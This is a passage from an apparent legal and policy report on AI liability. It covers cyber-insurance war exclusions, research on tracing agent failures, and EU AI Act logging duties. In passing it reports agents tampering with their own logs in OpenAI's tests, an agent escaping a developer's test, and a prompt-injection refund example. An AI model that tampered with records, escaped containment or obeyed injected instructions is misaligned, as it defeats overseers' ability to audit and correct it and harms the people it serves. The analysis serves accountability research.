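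A business with an older policy can cite the new exclusions as evidence that the old wording covered AI. PropertyCasualty360's commentary supports this argument by acknowledging that adding one of the exclusion forms will generally reduce coverage. But it also describes AI as an exposure that ISO never contemplated in its general liability products, and an insurer would surely cite that in response.

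A business can avoid some of these arguments by negotiating before it renews its policy. Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions to the AI exclusion for bodily injury, property damage and security failures. An exception for bodily injury would restore the pharmacy's €200,000 of cover, but a small pharmacy has little power to make its insurer agree to one.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted any of these AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no leading case. She expects the first disputes to involve directors' and officers' insurance or errors and omissions insurance, where Berkley's exclusion applies. A ruling in one of those disputes might not settle what ISO's narrower forms mean.

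## The NotPetya litigation over who the attacker was

Courts have yet to interpret the AI exclusions, but judges in New Jersey have ruled on an older exclusion that depends on who launched an attack. The case arose from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in June 2017. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, which refused to pay because they believed Russia was responsible. The judges decided the case without determining whether Russia was behind the attack.

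### The attack and Merck's claim

According to the appeal ruling, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya reached Merck through M.E.Doc, a program that businesses use to send tax data to Ukraine's government. Somebody had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc and hidden malicious code in the program's updates, which Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded automatically. On 27 June, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, and it eventually infected more than 40,000. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, as criminals' software does. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

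Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any loss they don't exclude. The policies expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage, so Merck did not have to prove who had attacked it. The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or anyone acting for them. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack, but the two sides disputed this. Many of the insurers settled, and eight remained by the appeal, with about $699 million at stake.

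### What "hostile or warlike" means

The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. The insurers knew that states sometimes carry out cyberattacks, but they had kept virtually the same wording for many years, so Merck was entitled to assume that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

The appeal court agreed on 1 May 2023. New Jersey follows the usual rules that an insurer must prove an exclusion applies and that courts read exclusions narrowly. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" described any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. The court held that the exclusion requires military action and did not cover an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, whether a government or a private actor was behind it. The court declined to decide which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

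The judges also relied on earlier cases. In one, two armed men hijacked a Pan Am aircraft, which was later blown up. The insurers lost because "war" meant hostilities between governments, or groups acting as governments, and they could not show that the hijackers qualified. In another, a parachute flare from an unidentified aeroplane burned down a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War. The insurer won although nobody knew whose aeroplane it was, because the flare had obviously been part of a military operation. The circumstances of an attack can therefore show that it was military even when nobody knows who carried it out, but cyberattacks rarely happen amid physical fighting that would show this.

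*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, criticises the trial judge for adding an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare to the exclusion and relying on cases older than the internet. The first objection has some force, because the exclusion expressly applies in peacetime. The appeal court's view that NotPetya had no military objective is also open to challenge. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included NotPetya, and Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014. But insurers can easily exclude cyberattacks by name, and Merck's insurers had not done so.

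The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal. On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, three insurers told the court that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The earlier appeal ruling stands, but it interprets wording that many cyber insurers have since replaced.

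### The Lloyd's requirement and the model clauses

Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents its underwriters, published four model exclusion clauses dated 25 November 2021, eleven days before Merck won at trial. In August 2022, Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381, which required all standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks from 31 March 2023.

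Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) sets out the minimum requirements. A policy must exclude war, as well as state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. It must make clear whether it covers computers outside the affected state. The parties also need a "robust" basis for attributing an attack to a state. *A cyber continuum*, by the broker Marsh McLennan, explains that an insurer cannot meet this last requirement by simply reserving the decision for itself. Syndicates may write their own clauses, but many use the association's.

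The association revised its four clauses in January 2023. They range from *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), the widest, to *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), the narrowest.

| Clause | State attack as part of a war | State attack that cripples a country | Other state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to a separate limit |
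| No. 3 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| No. 4 | Excluded | Excluded, except for computers outside that country | Covered |

"Cripples" is shorthand for having a major detrimental impact on a country's security or defence, or on its functioning because an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity has failed. The clauses do not specify how long the failure must last. Simmons & Simmons ask whether the exclusion would still apply if a country restored its security quickly.

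Merck might have lost under any of these clauses. If its insurers had proved that Russia launched NotPetya as part of its war against Ukraine, the terms in the first column would have excluded the loss, including damage to computers in New Jersey. If the attack had crippled Ukraine but had not been part of the war, clause No. 4 would have excluded only the damage to Merck's computers in Ukraine.

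The 2023 revision also changed which attacks count as state attacks. The 2021 clauses applied to operations "by or on behalf of a state", whereas the new ones require the state to carry out, direct or control the operation. The exclusion is therefore harder to apply to patriotic hackers who act without orders. The revision also dropped a separate exclusion for retaliatory attacks between seven named countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

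In May 2024, Lloyd's sorted the market's clauses into seven types. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) banned insurance policies with non-compliant clauses from July of that year. From January 2025 it also banned clauses that covered wartime cyberattacks outside the warring countries, the kind of clause that would have suited Merck best. A syndicate may still sell such cover, but only as a clearly separate grant of coverage.

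### How an insurer shows that a state was responsible

The 2021 clauses, such as *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), place the burden of proof on the insurer and then set out three situations:

- **The government has blamed another state.** A statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are located is the "primary but not exclusive" factor. It carries great weight but does not settle the matter.
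- **The government has not yet spoken.** The insurer may rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference that a state was responsible, and pays nothing during this period.
- **The government takes unreasonably long, says nothing or says it cannot tell.** The insurer must prove attribution with whatever other evidence is available.

The second rule can matter a great deal to a business that needs money to recover. The American government publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The clause does not define an unreasonable delay, so the insurer and policyholder could also argue about when the waiting period ended.

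The association removed the no-payment rule in 2023. One set of revised clauses leaves the insurer's burden of proof unchanged and requires both sides to consider the objectively reasonable evidence available to them, which "may include" a government's statement. A second set, including another version of No. 4, has no attribution paragraph, so the ordinary rule that insurers must prove exclusions would normally apply. The association's list of approved wordings, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), includes clauses from Beazley, Mosaic and Zurich that also have no attribution paragraph. Syndicates that use them must explain to Lloyd's how they plan to handle attribution.

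Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) kept more of the older approach. If the affected country's government has not attributed the attack, the insurer may rely on a "reasonable inference" from the evidence available to it. If the government does not or cannot attribute the attack, the insurer must prove attribution. A government that has said nothing for three months arguably meets both conditions, and the clause does not specify when the insurer's inference is no longer enough.

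### An attack by an agent of unknown origin

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's network and erases its appointment records, which costs the group $10 million. Experts estimate a 40% chance that a foreign state sent the agent, a 35% chance that a criminal did, and a 25% chance that it escaped from a developer's test. No country is at war, and the attack is far too small to cripple a country.

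The hospital group must first show that its cyber policy covers the event. Insurance Journal reported in August 2026 that insurers are unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits their definitions of an attacker. Even if an escaped test agent doesn't fit them, there is a 75% chance that a state or a criminal attacked deliberately, so the group can prove its case. The insurer must then prove that the exclusion applies.

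| Clause | Payment if the insurer proves a state was responsible | Payment if the origin stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, 2021 version | Nothing | Possibly nothing while a government may still speak, then $10 million |
| No. 1, 2023 version | Nothing | $10 million |
| No. 2, 2023 version, with a $1 million limit for state attacks | $1 million | $10 million |
| No. 3 or No. 4, 2023 version | $10 million | $10 million |

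If the insurer has the burden of proof, doubt helps the hospital group, because a 40% chance that a state was responsible does not prove that one was. If the insurer may rely on an inference, doubt can help the insurer, at least for a time. The insurer would argue that a state is the most likely explanation and therefore a reasonable one to infer. The group would reply that there is a 60% chance that no state was involved. The group has the better argument, because the most likely of several explanations can still be improbable, which is why the owners of the *Popi M* lost. But the group might have to go to court to establish this, and it needs the money now to restore its systems.

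The pharmacy in the example would not get as far as this dispute, because it cannot prove that there was an attack. That uncertainty hurts the policyholder, whereas uncertainty about who the attacker was mostly hurts the insurer.

AI agents may make it harder to prove that a state was responsible. Investigators have often treated great skill as a sign of a state, because few criminals could match it. In Hinton (2026), in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State*, Jake Bernardes of the security company Gambit argues that agents now let one unskilled person appear as capable as a state. Bernardes has a commercial interest in such warnings, but a simple calculation shows what would follow if he is right. Suppose states carry out 10% of attacks, and that 60% of their attacks but only 2% of criminals' attacks look highly skilled. The chance that a state carried out a given skilled-looking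 attack is then

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 77%.

If agents raise the criminals' figure from 2% to 30%, the result falls to about 18%. An insurer that could once have relied largely on the attacker's skill as evidence would need other evidence, such as intercepted messages or payments, much of which only governments can obtain.

The possibility that the intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a test makes it even riskier to infer a state attacker. Before Hugging Face knew who had broken into its systems in July 2026, an insurer that inferred a state from the intruder's skill would have been wrong. A private developer's accident is not a state operation under any of the model clauses. The answer is less clear if the developer was testing the agent for a defence ministry. The insurer would say that the state had directed the test, but the policyholder could point out that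 the 2023 clauses cover the use of a computer "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state" *to* disrupt systems or take information, which suggests that the state must have intended such a result. It is also hard to describe an escaped agent as under a state's control.

### The arguments over the clauses

Insurers mainly argue that one state-backed attack could cause more losses than they can pay. WTW's *War exclusions in cyber policies* (2023) reports Lloyd's view that states, with their large resources, pose the greatest threat of malicious software that destroys systems at many organisations at once. Turk, the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, adds that a state's aim may be to disrupt another country, whereas most criminals want money. Insurance Journal cites Munich Re's estimate that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, which is less than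 the total of eleven losses the size of Merck's.

This is a good reason to limit payments for enormous attacks, but a weaker reason to make cover depend on who was responsible. Turk concedes that some state-backed attacks pose no such risk and that other events do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. An agent that escaped from a test could also damage thousands of companies, and the state-attack clauses would not protect their insurers. Conversely, Clause No. 1 excludes a state's theft of files from a single small business, a loss that insurers could easily pool.

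Policyholders object to both the breadth of the clauses and the difficulty of applying them. The law firm Anderson Kill, in *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022), sees the Lloyd's requirement as an attempt to widen the traditional war exclusion when businesses already struggle to find adequate cyber cover. Another law firm, Carey Olsen, sees a problem with relying on a government or intelligence service to certify who was responsible. A government may keep its evidence secret, or avoid blaming an ally or a country it is negotiating with, so a hospital's insurance could depend on its government's foreign policy.

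Some of the criticism goes too far. Only No. 1 of the four clauses excludes every state attack, and under No. 3 a hospital remains covered for a state attack outside war that does not cripple a country. A WTW report cited by S&P Global lists common misconceptions about the clauses, including that all four exclude every state attack and that businesses providing essential services have no cover. Simmons & Simmons also suggest that an insurer could pay for the emergency response while it investigates and reserve the right to dispute the rest of the claim. That would ease the problem of delay, but a policyholder has little assurance of it unless the policy requires such payments.

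A better clause would limit an insurer's losses according to how far an attack spreads, whether a state, a criminal or an escaped agent launched it. The insurer would have to prove only how many organisations the attack had affected. The association's list already includes a Chubb endorsement for "widespread events", though Chubb combines it with a war exclusion. However, a company could receive less money under such a limit because the attack also hit other organisations, and it would not know in advance how much cover it had.

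Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that the new cyber wordings were largely untested. The firm thinks an English court might well reach a different conclusion from the one in *Merck*, partly because insurers have since rewritten their policies with cyberattacks in mind. The association gives no advice on whether its approved clauses will work. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported in August 2026 that some insurers were again selling cover for state-backed attacks.

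## Experiments in tracing failures to a component or operator

Merck won in court without anyone proving who had attacked it, because its policies covered every loss they did not exclude. The patient in the pharmacy example has no such policy and needs to prove a cause. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often engineers can find the cause of a failure.

### From an agent to an account

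When a stranger's agent does damage, the company that hosts its model usually has a record of the account behind it, but cannot pick that record out from everyone else's. Chocron and colleagues propose giving the host something to search for, which they call a canary:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference code in a reply to the agent's message, and notes the time.
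3. It sends the code and a narrow time window to each company that hosts models.
4. Each host searches the inputs its models received in that window and looks up the account behind any session that contains the code.

The host can then warn or suspend the customer, or identify them if a court orders it. Nobody outside the host sees other customers' sessions.

In tests with deployers who were not trying to hide, the search found every code that the researchers put into a conversation or into a web server's responses during a hacking exercise. Codes on ordinary web pages were sometimes lost because many agents shorten a page before the model sees it. When another language model did the shortening, codes in the best positions still got through more than 60% of the time.

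An agent that transcribes phone calls may garble a code, so the researchers also tried canaries based on meaning. They randomly chose five traits, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, from a longer list and worked them into the content. A classifier then looked for sessions with at least three of the five traits (four for web pages and hacking exercises).

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
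|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 other sessions are active in the time window, a search for a marked web page returns about 106 of them by mistake along with the right one. Requiring all five traits cuts the false matches to about 20 sessions (2.0%), but the search then finds only 86.3% of marked pages. Investigators can use such a list as a starting point. A long random code produces almost no false matches, since another customer's session is very unlikely to contain it.

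The rates may also make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The conversations were synthetic, the false-match rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions, and the marked web pages and exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data.

The method cannot trace an agent whose deployer runs the model on its own machines or whose host keeps no logs. Somebody also has to reach the agent while it is still active, or guess where it will go next. This second limit may be avoidable, because Chocron and colleagues count any long passage that is unique within the time window as a usable code, so a victim whose page already contained an unusual order number could ask hosts to search for it afterwards. Even a perfect match shows only that a session read the text, so the victim still needs server records to connect that session with the damage.

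### Finding the mistake in a log

Once investigators know whose agent it was, they have to find out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task that much of the later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents share the work. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

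Scores have since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones and then trace the error back to its source. It identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%.

Failures remain harder to trace in long logs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 50.0% of the benchmark's shorter logs but only 32.8% of its longer ones. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) got similar results by asking Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 50.8% on logs averaging 9 steps and 35.7% on logs averaging 29. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better on the longer logs.

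Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about a failure than their answers do. One small model named the right step in at most 14.3% of the shorter logs, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations found it in 47.6%. Better methods could therefore raise the scores further without better models.

The best results come from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. DeFA finds the exact step 80.3% of the time on 300 of these runs. The labels are more reliable than the experts' because the makers caused each failure themselves. But a run with one planted error is much simpler than a real failure, in which several things may have gone wrong.

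A court would have two further problems with these scores. First, the "agents" in Who&When are roles within one system, such as a web searcher and an assistant, and in the automatically generated systems they all run on the same model. A judge who knows that the assistant failed still cannot tell whether to blame the model developer or the vendor. Second, knowing which step failed does not identify the responsible company either, because a model may misread a date when the vendor's software supplies it in an ambiguous format.

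The other problem is that these methods rely only on the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that one cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive mistake by what would have happened without it, but the experts judged that by reading the logs, without correcting the step and running the system again.

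### Replaying the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) runs the system again. In its example, a customer-support agent reads a message with an injected instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah's software keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, changes one thing, and runs the agent from there many times. The change can be a fresh decision at that step, a different action, a different tool result, an edit to the text the agent had read, or another model. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly replaces a step with a corrected version and re-executes everything after it.

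Deleting the planted text is the most direct way to tell an injected instruction from the agent's own error. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 90 of 100 replays with the text and in 5 of 100 without it. Then at most 5 of those 90 refunds would have happened anyway, so the chance that the text made the difference is at least

(90 − 5) ÷ 90 ≈ 94%.

By this reasoning, a suspected cause meets the more-likely-than-not standard if removing it more than halves the failure rate. Investigators need enough replays to measure the failure rate with and without the suspected cause, and the replays have to resemble the original event.

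The same approach can help identify which company's component caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing the agent, the software around it or its environment, while keeping the rest the same, to see whether the failure goes away. If the failure disappears with a different model but persists with different surrounding software, the evidence points to the model developer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also insists on a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes.

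Faithful replays are surprisingly hard to produce. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model with its randomness setting at zero received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The server's arithmetic varies slightly with the number of other requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. Special software removes this variation, but only on the same type of hardware and with the same software versions. A patient's expert who rents access to the model over the internet can't control the server's load, hardware or software.

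Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that restored copies of a test environment can agree with one another without reproducing the original run. They saved an environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The environment's tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed script replaced the model. The five copies always behaved the same way, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

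An expert who shows a court five identical replays has therefore not shown that any of them matches what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could compare their copies with the original run, but an investigator of a real accident has only the log. The investigator also needs a safe copy of every system the agent used, because replaying the failure on the real systems could repeat the harm, such as cancelling a patient's prescription. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave real ones for later work.

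### Why there is often no single culprit

Randomness can make an irrelevant step appear to have caused a failure. Mahale works through a chain in which one step retrieves a fact, a later step acts on it faithfully 90% of the time, and two other steps have no influence on the outcome. If an investigator restarts the run from an irrelevant step that comes before the retrieval, the agent also redoes the retrieval. The result changes just as much as it would after a restart from the retrieval itself, so the two steps get identical scores.

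Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original random draws for all later steps. The irrelevant steps then score zero, as they should. But in about one run in ten the retrieval also scores exactly zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the later action cancel out, so a zero score does not prove that a step played no part in the failure.

Shah instead proposes blaming the last step at which a fresh decision would still have changed the outcome. Mahale ran both methods on 60 examples of the chain. Under Shah's method, blame always fell on the action, while under Mahale's it fell on the retrieval in 52 examples. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because one identifies where the outcome became inevitable and the other which step made the difference. If one company supplied the retrieved data and another the software that acted on it, each company's expert would have a respectable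 method for blaming the other company. Mahale also planned an experiment on a live, regulated system, but had none available and published only the plan.

Two faults can also interact. Suppose the pharmacy's agent does have a complete log and its run can be replayed exactly. Investigators find one fault in the model and another in the vendor's software, so they replay the run 100 times with each combination of repairs.

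| Prescriptions cancelled in 100 replays | If both faults are needed | If either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault repaired | 100 | 100 |
| Only the model repaired | 0 | 100 |
| Only the vendor's software repaired | 0 | 100 |
| Both repaired | 0 | 0 |

When repairs are tested one at a time, Hu and colleagues' measure gives each of two faults a score of 1 if the harm required both faults, and 0 if either fault alone was enough to cause it. In both cases, the two scores do not add up to the harm that occurred.

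The Shapley value, which Shah borrows from game theory, divides the harm into shares that add up to the total. Each fault's share is the average effect of adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the faults one at a time. If both faults are needed to cause the 100 cancellations, a fault adds none when it comes first and 100 when it comes second, so its share is 50. If either fault is enough, it adds 100 when it comes first and none when it comes second, so its share is still 50. In a simulation of two faults that cause harm only together, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, each close to half of the true total of 0.91.

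An even split is convenient for dividing damages, but it doesn't show whether both faults were needed to cause the harm or either was enough, which is the difference that matters most for liability. Each fault passes the but-for test if both were needed, but neither passes if either was enough, and the patient then needs a court willing to relax the test.

### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) distinguishes these two situations by grading each cause. To calculate the grade, investigators count the faults they have to repair together to prevent the harm, add the number of other facts they have to hold fixed, and divide 1 by the total. In the example, each fault gets a grade of 1 if both were needed to cause the harm and ½ if either was enough.

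Audita combines this grading with a signed record. Every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system discards commands that never took effect, grades those that remain, and replays the run to confirm each cause. It then reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as a negligence claim requires. This means it can report that an agent was careless but didn't affect the outcome, or that an agent contributed to the harm without doing anything wrong.

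Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school maths problems, in three sets of 480 cases. They measured the gap between reported and true degrees of responsibility, where 0 is perfect. A language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589, Shapley values scored 0.223, and Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. In at least 95% of the failures, one model made a mistake and another, which had a duty to combine the answers properly, failed to prevent the wrong result, so they shared the fault and naming a single culprit would have left one of them out.

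Audita was also tested on simulated factory accidents with structures drawn from 42 public reports of robot accidents, and it graded every one correctly. The most informative test used 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed nobody, but the language models that read the logs named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This result matters to anyone considering using a chatbot's reading of a log as evidence in court.

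Audita's perfect score shows that the program applies its theory of causation correctly, but not that a judge would agree with it, because Du and Chen use the same theory to compute the true responsibility. The guarantees also assume that the system replays exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination out of the recorded messages, Audita missed some of the responsibility but assigned none wrongly. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, no better than language models reading the same logs.

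The verdicts also depend heavily on which duties are registered for each agent. Changing only those duties changed who was culpable in 69.8% of incidents. A vendor that writes the list has an incentive to give its own agents few duties. An agent that meets all its duties but makes an honest mistake is not culpable. That makes sense under negligence law, but the EU's product liability rules might treat the same mistake as a defect.

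### Unaltered records and complete records

All these methods depend on the log, which usually belongs to a company that may be liable. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If anyone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. If the company also publishes the latest code regularly, it cannot quietly rewrite the whole log.

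This proves that nobody altered the entries, but not that the log contains everything that happened. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) calls these two properties integrity and completeness. An email that the system never logged leaves no broken code, so the check cannot detect that it is missing.

In their proposed design, separate programs called witnesses record an event whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers its entries, so if entry 41 is followed by entry 43, an investigator knows that one is missing. The agents cannot instruct the witnesses, which is a sensible precaution because the agents in OpenAI's tests tampered with their own logs. But the numbering reveals gaps only in the channels that a witness watches, so it would not show that an agent had also received text through a channel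 nobody listed.

Completeness could decide the pharmacy case. Suppose a log of everything the agent read has survived, but no other records have, and it contains no planted text. If the log proves only integrity, an unrecorded email could still have carried an injected instruction. If it also proves completeness, the investigators can rule out that explanation and rescale the other two:

model error: 45 ÷ 75 = 60%; vendor's software: 30 ÷ 75 = 40%.

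A model error is now more likely than not, even though there is no new evidence about the model. The patient would still have to show that the error was a defect or resulted from carelessness, but the claim against the developer would no longer fail on causation in an English court. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer logs that cannot rule out an attack.

Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence:

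| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An account based on reading the log | A hypothesis |
| A log with proof of integrity and completeness | A description of what the log recorded |
| The same log, plus replays with a stated margin of error | A claim about what caused the harm |
| All of this, plus witnesses run by independent organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

These limits are stricter than a court's, since a judge can name a responsible party from circumstantial evidence. The researchers worry that investigators will confidently name the wrong party from a log alone. That worry seems justified, since the language models blamed someone for every accident that was nobody's fault. However, HANSARD is only a design, and nobody has measured how much its witnesses would slow an agent down or how often its conclusions would be wrong.

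### What would satisfy a court

Canaries help most to identify whose agent it was. If an exact code is found in one customer's session and server records show that the same agent did the damage, this evidence could fully convince even a German judge. A match on mood and layout could not do so, because it may fit dozens of other sessions.

If a log contains an injected instruction, replaying the run without it can show whether it contributed to the failure. That evidence can meet the 50% standard and sometimes far exceed it, as in the refund example. Reproducing the failure exactly is realistic when a company runs the model on its own machines and has saved its full state. If the model runs on someone else's servers, an expert can usually offer only failure rates. None of these tools can show why a model misread a date, but a patient who sues over a defective product may not need to know.

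The hardest cases are still those in which several faults combine to cause a failure. Replays can show that two faults were each necessary, which is enough to prove but-for causation against both companies. But the Shapley value is only one possible rule for dividing the damages between them.

DeFA's 52.7% accuracy is an average over a benchmark, and similar methods do much worse on long logs. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right for the log in front of the court, although it might seem just enough to meet the English civil standard of "more likely than not". Identifying the step that failed also may not identify the company responsible. American judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. The benchmarks provide an error rate, but nobody yet knows the rate for real accidents.

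In the pharmacy example as it stands, none of this helps, because the log that an investigator would read or replay is gone.

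## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the incentives they create

Companies decide long before an accident what their AI systems log and how long to keep the logs. The EU's AI Act (2024) will limit those choices by requiring "high-risk" systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the records for at least six months. The Act gives victims no claim for damages, but these duties affect who wins a lawsuit because the log is often the only evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

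### Who must record and keep what

The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For an agent, this is normally the vendor.

| Provision | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
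| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 73(6) | Vendor | Investigate a serious incident without disturbing the evidence | August 2026, in principle |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, monitoring it after its sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, the vendor decides which events are relevant to the three purposes.

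activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the vendor's duty to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same wording for deployers. A model developer that only supplies the model has neither duty. The Act does require the vendor to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide, and a careful vendor could use that agreement to make the developer keep logs too.

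Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the vendor must report an incident as soon as it finds that its system probably caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident (10 if someone died). The vendor must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

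This gives evidence only limited protection. Once a vendor has informed the authorities, it may alter the system. The bar also covers only investigations, so it does not clearly stop a routine update, and it does not stop the model developer from retiring the version that was running on the day of the incident. Mahale points out that Article 73 does not require the vendor to base its investigation on any particular record. Authorities will be able to demand the logs from the vendor, but a victim will have to obtain them through a lawsuit.

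### Why many agents fall outside the duties

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The system can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its vendor intends it for a purpose on the Act's list, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. A listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system does not materially influence the decision.

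Both tests depend on what the vendor intends the system to do, not on what it could damage. A coding agent, a shopping assistant and an agent that answers email meet neither test. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would not be classified as high-risk.

A vendor may not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by calling its agent general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its vendor presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting job applications. If the final guidelines keep this rule, vendors of general office agents will have to choose between logging and excluding the listed uses in all their materials, and many will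 probably choose exclusion. A deployer that then adapts the agent to sort job applications becomes the provider in the vendor's place and must make the system log events, although it may have no access to the code. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The agent in the pharmacy example is probably not high-risk either, because managing a pharmacy's prescriptions is not on the list. The agent could qualify as a medical device if it did something medical, such as checking doses, but software that only processes orders is unlikely to. If it were a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The companies may therefore have lost the logs without breaking the AI Act.

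Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. This duty applies whatever a customer uses the model for, but it does not require developers to log every session.

### The postponement and the draft standard

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. The lawmakers said that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

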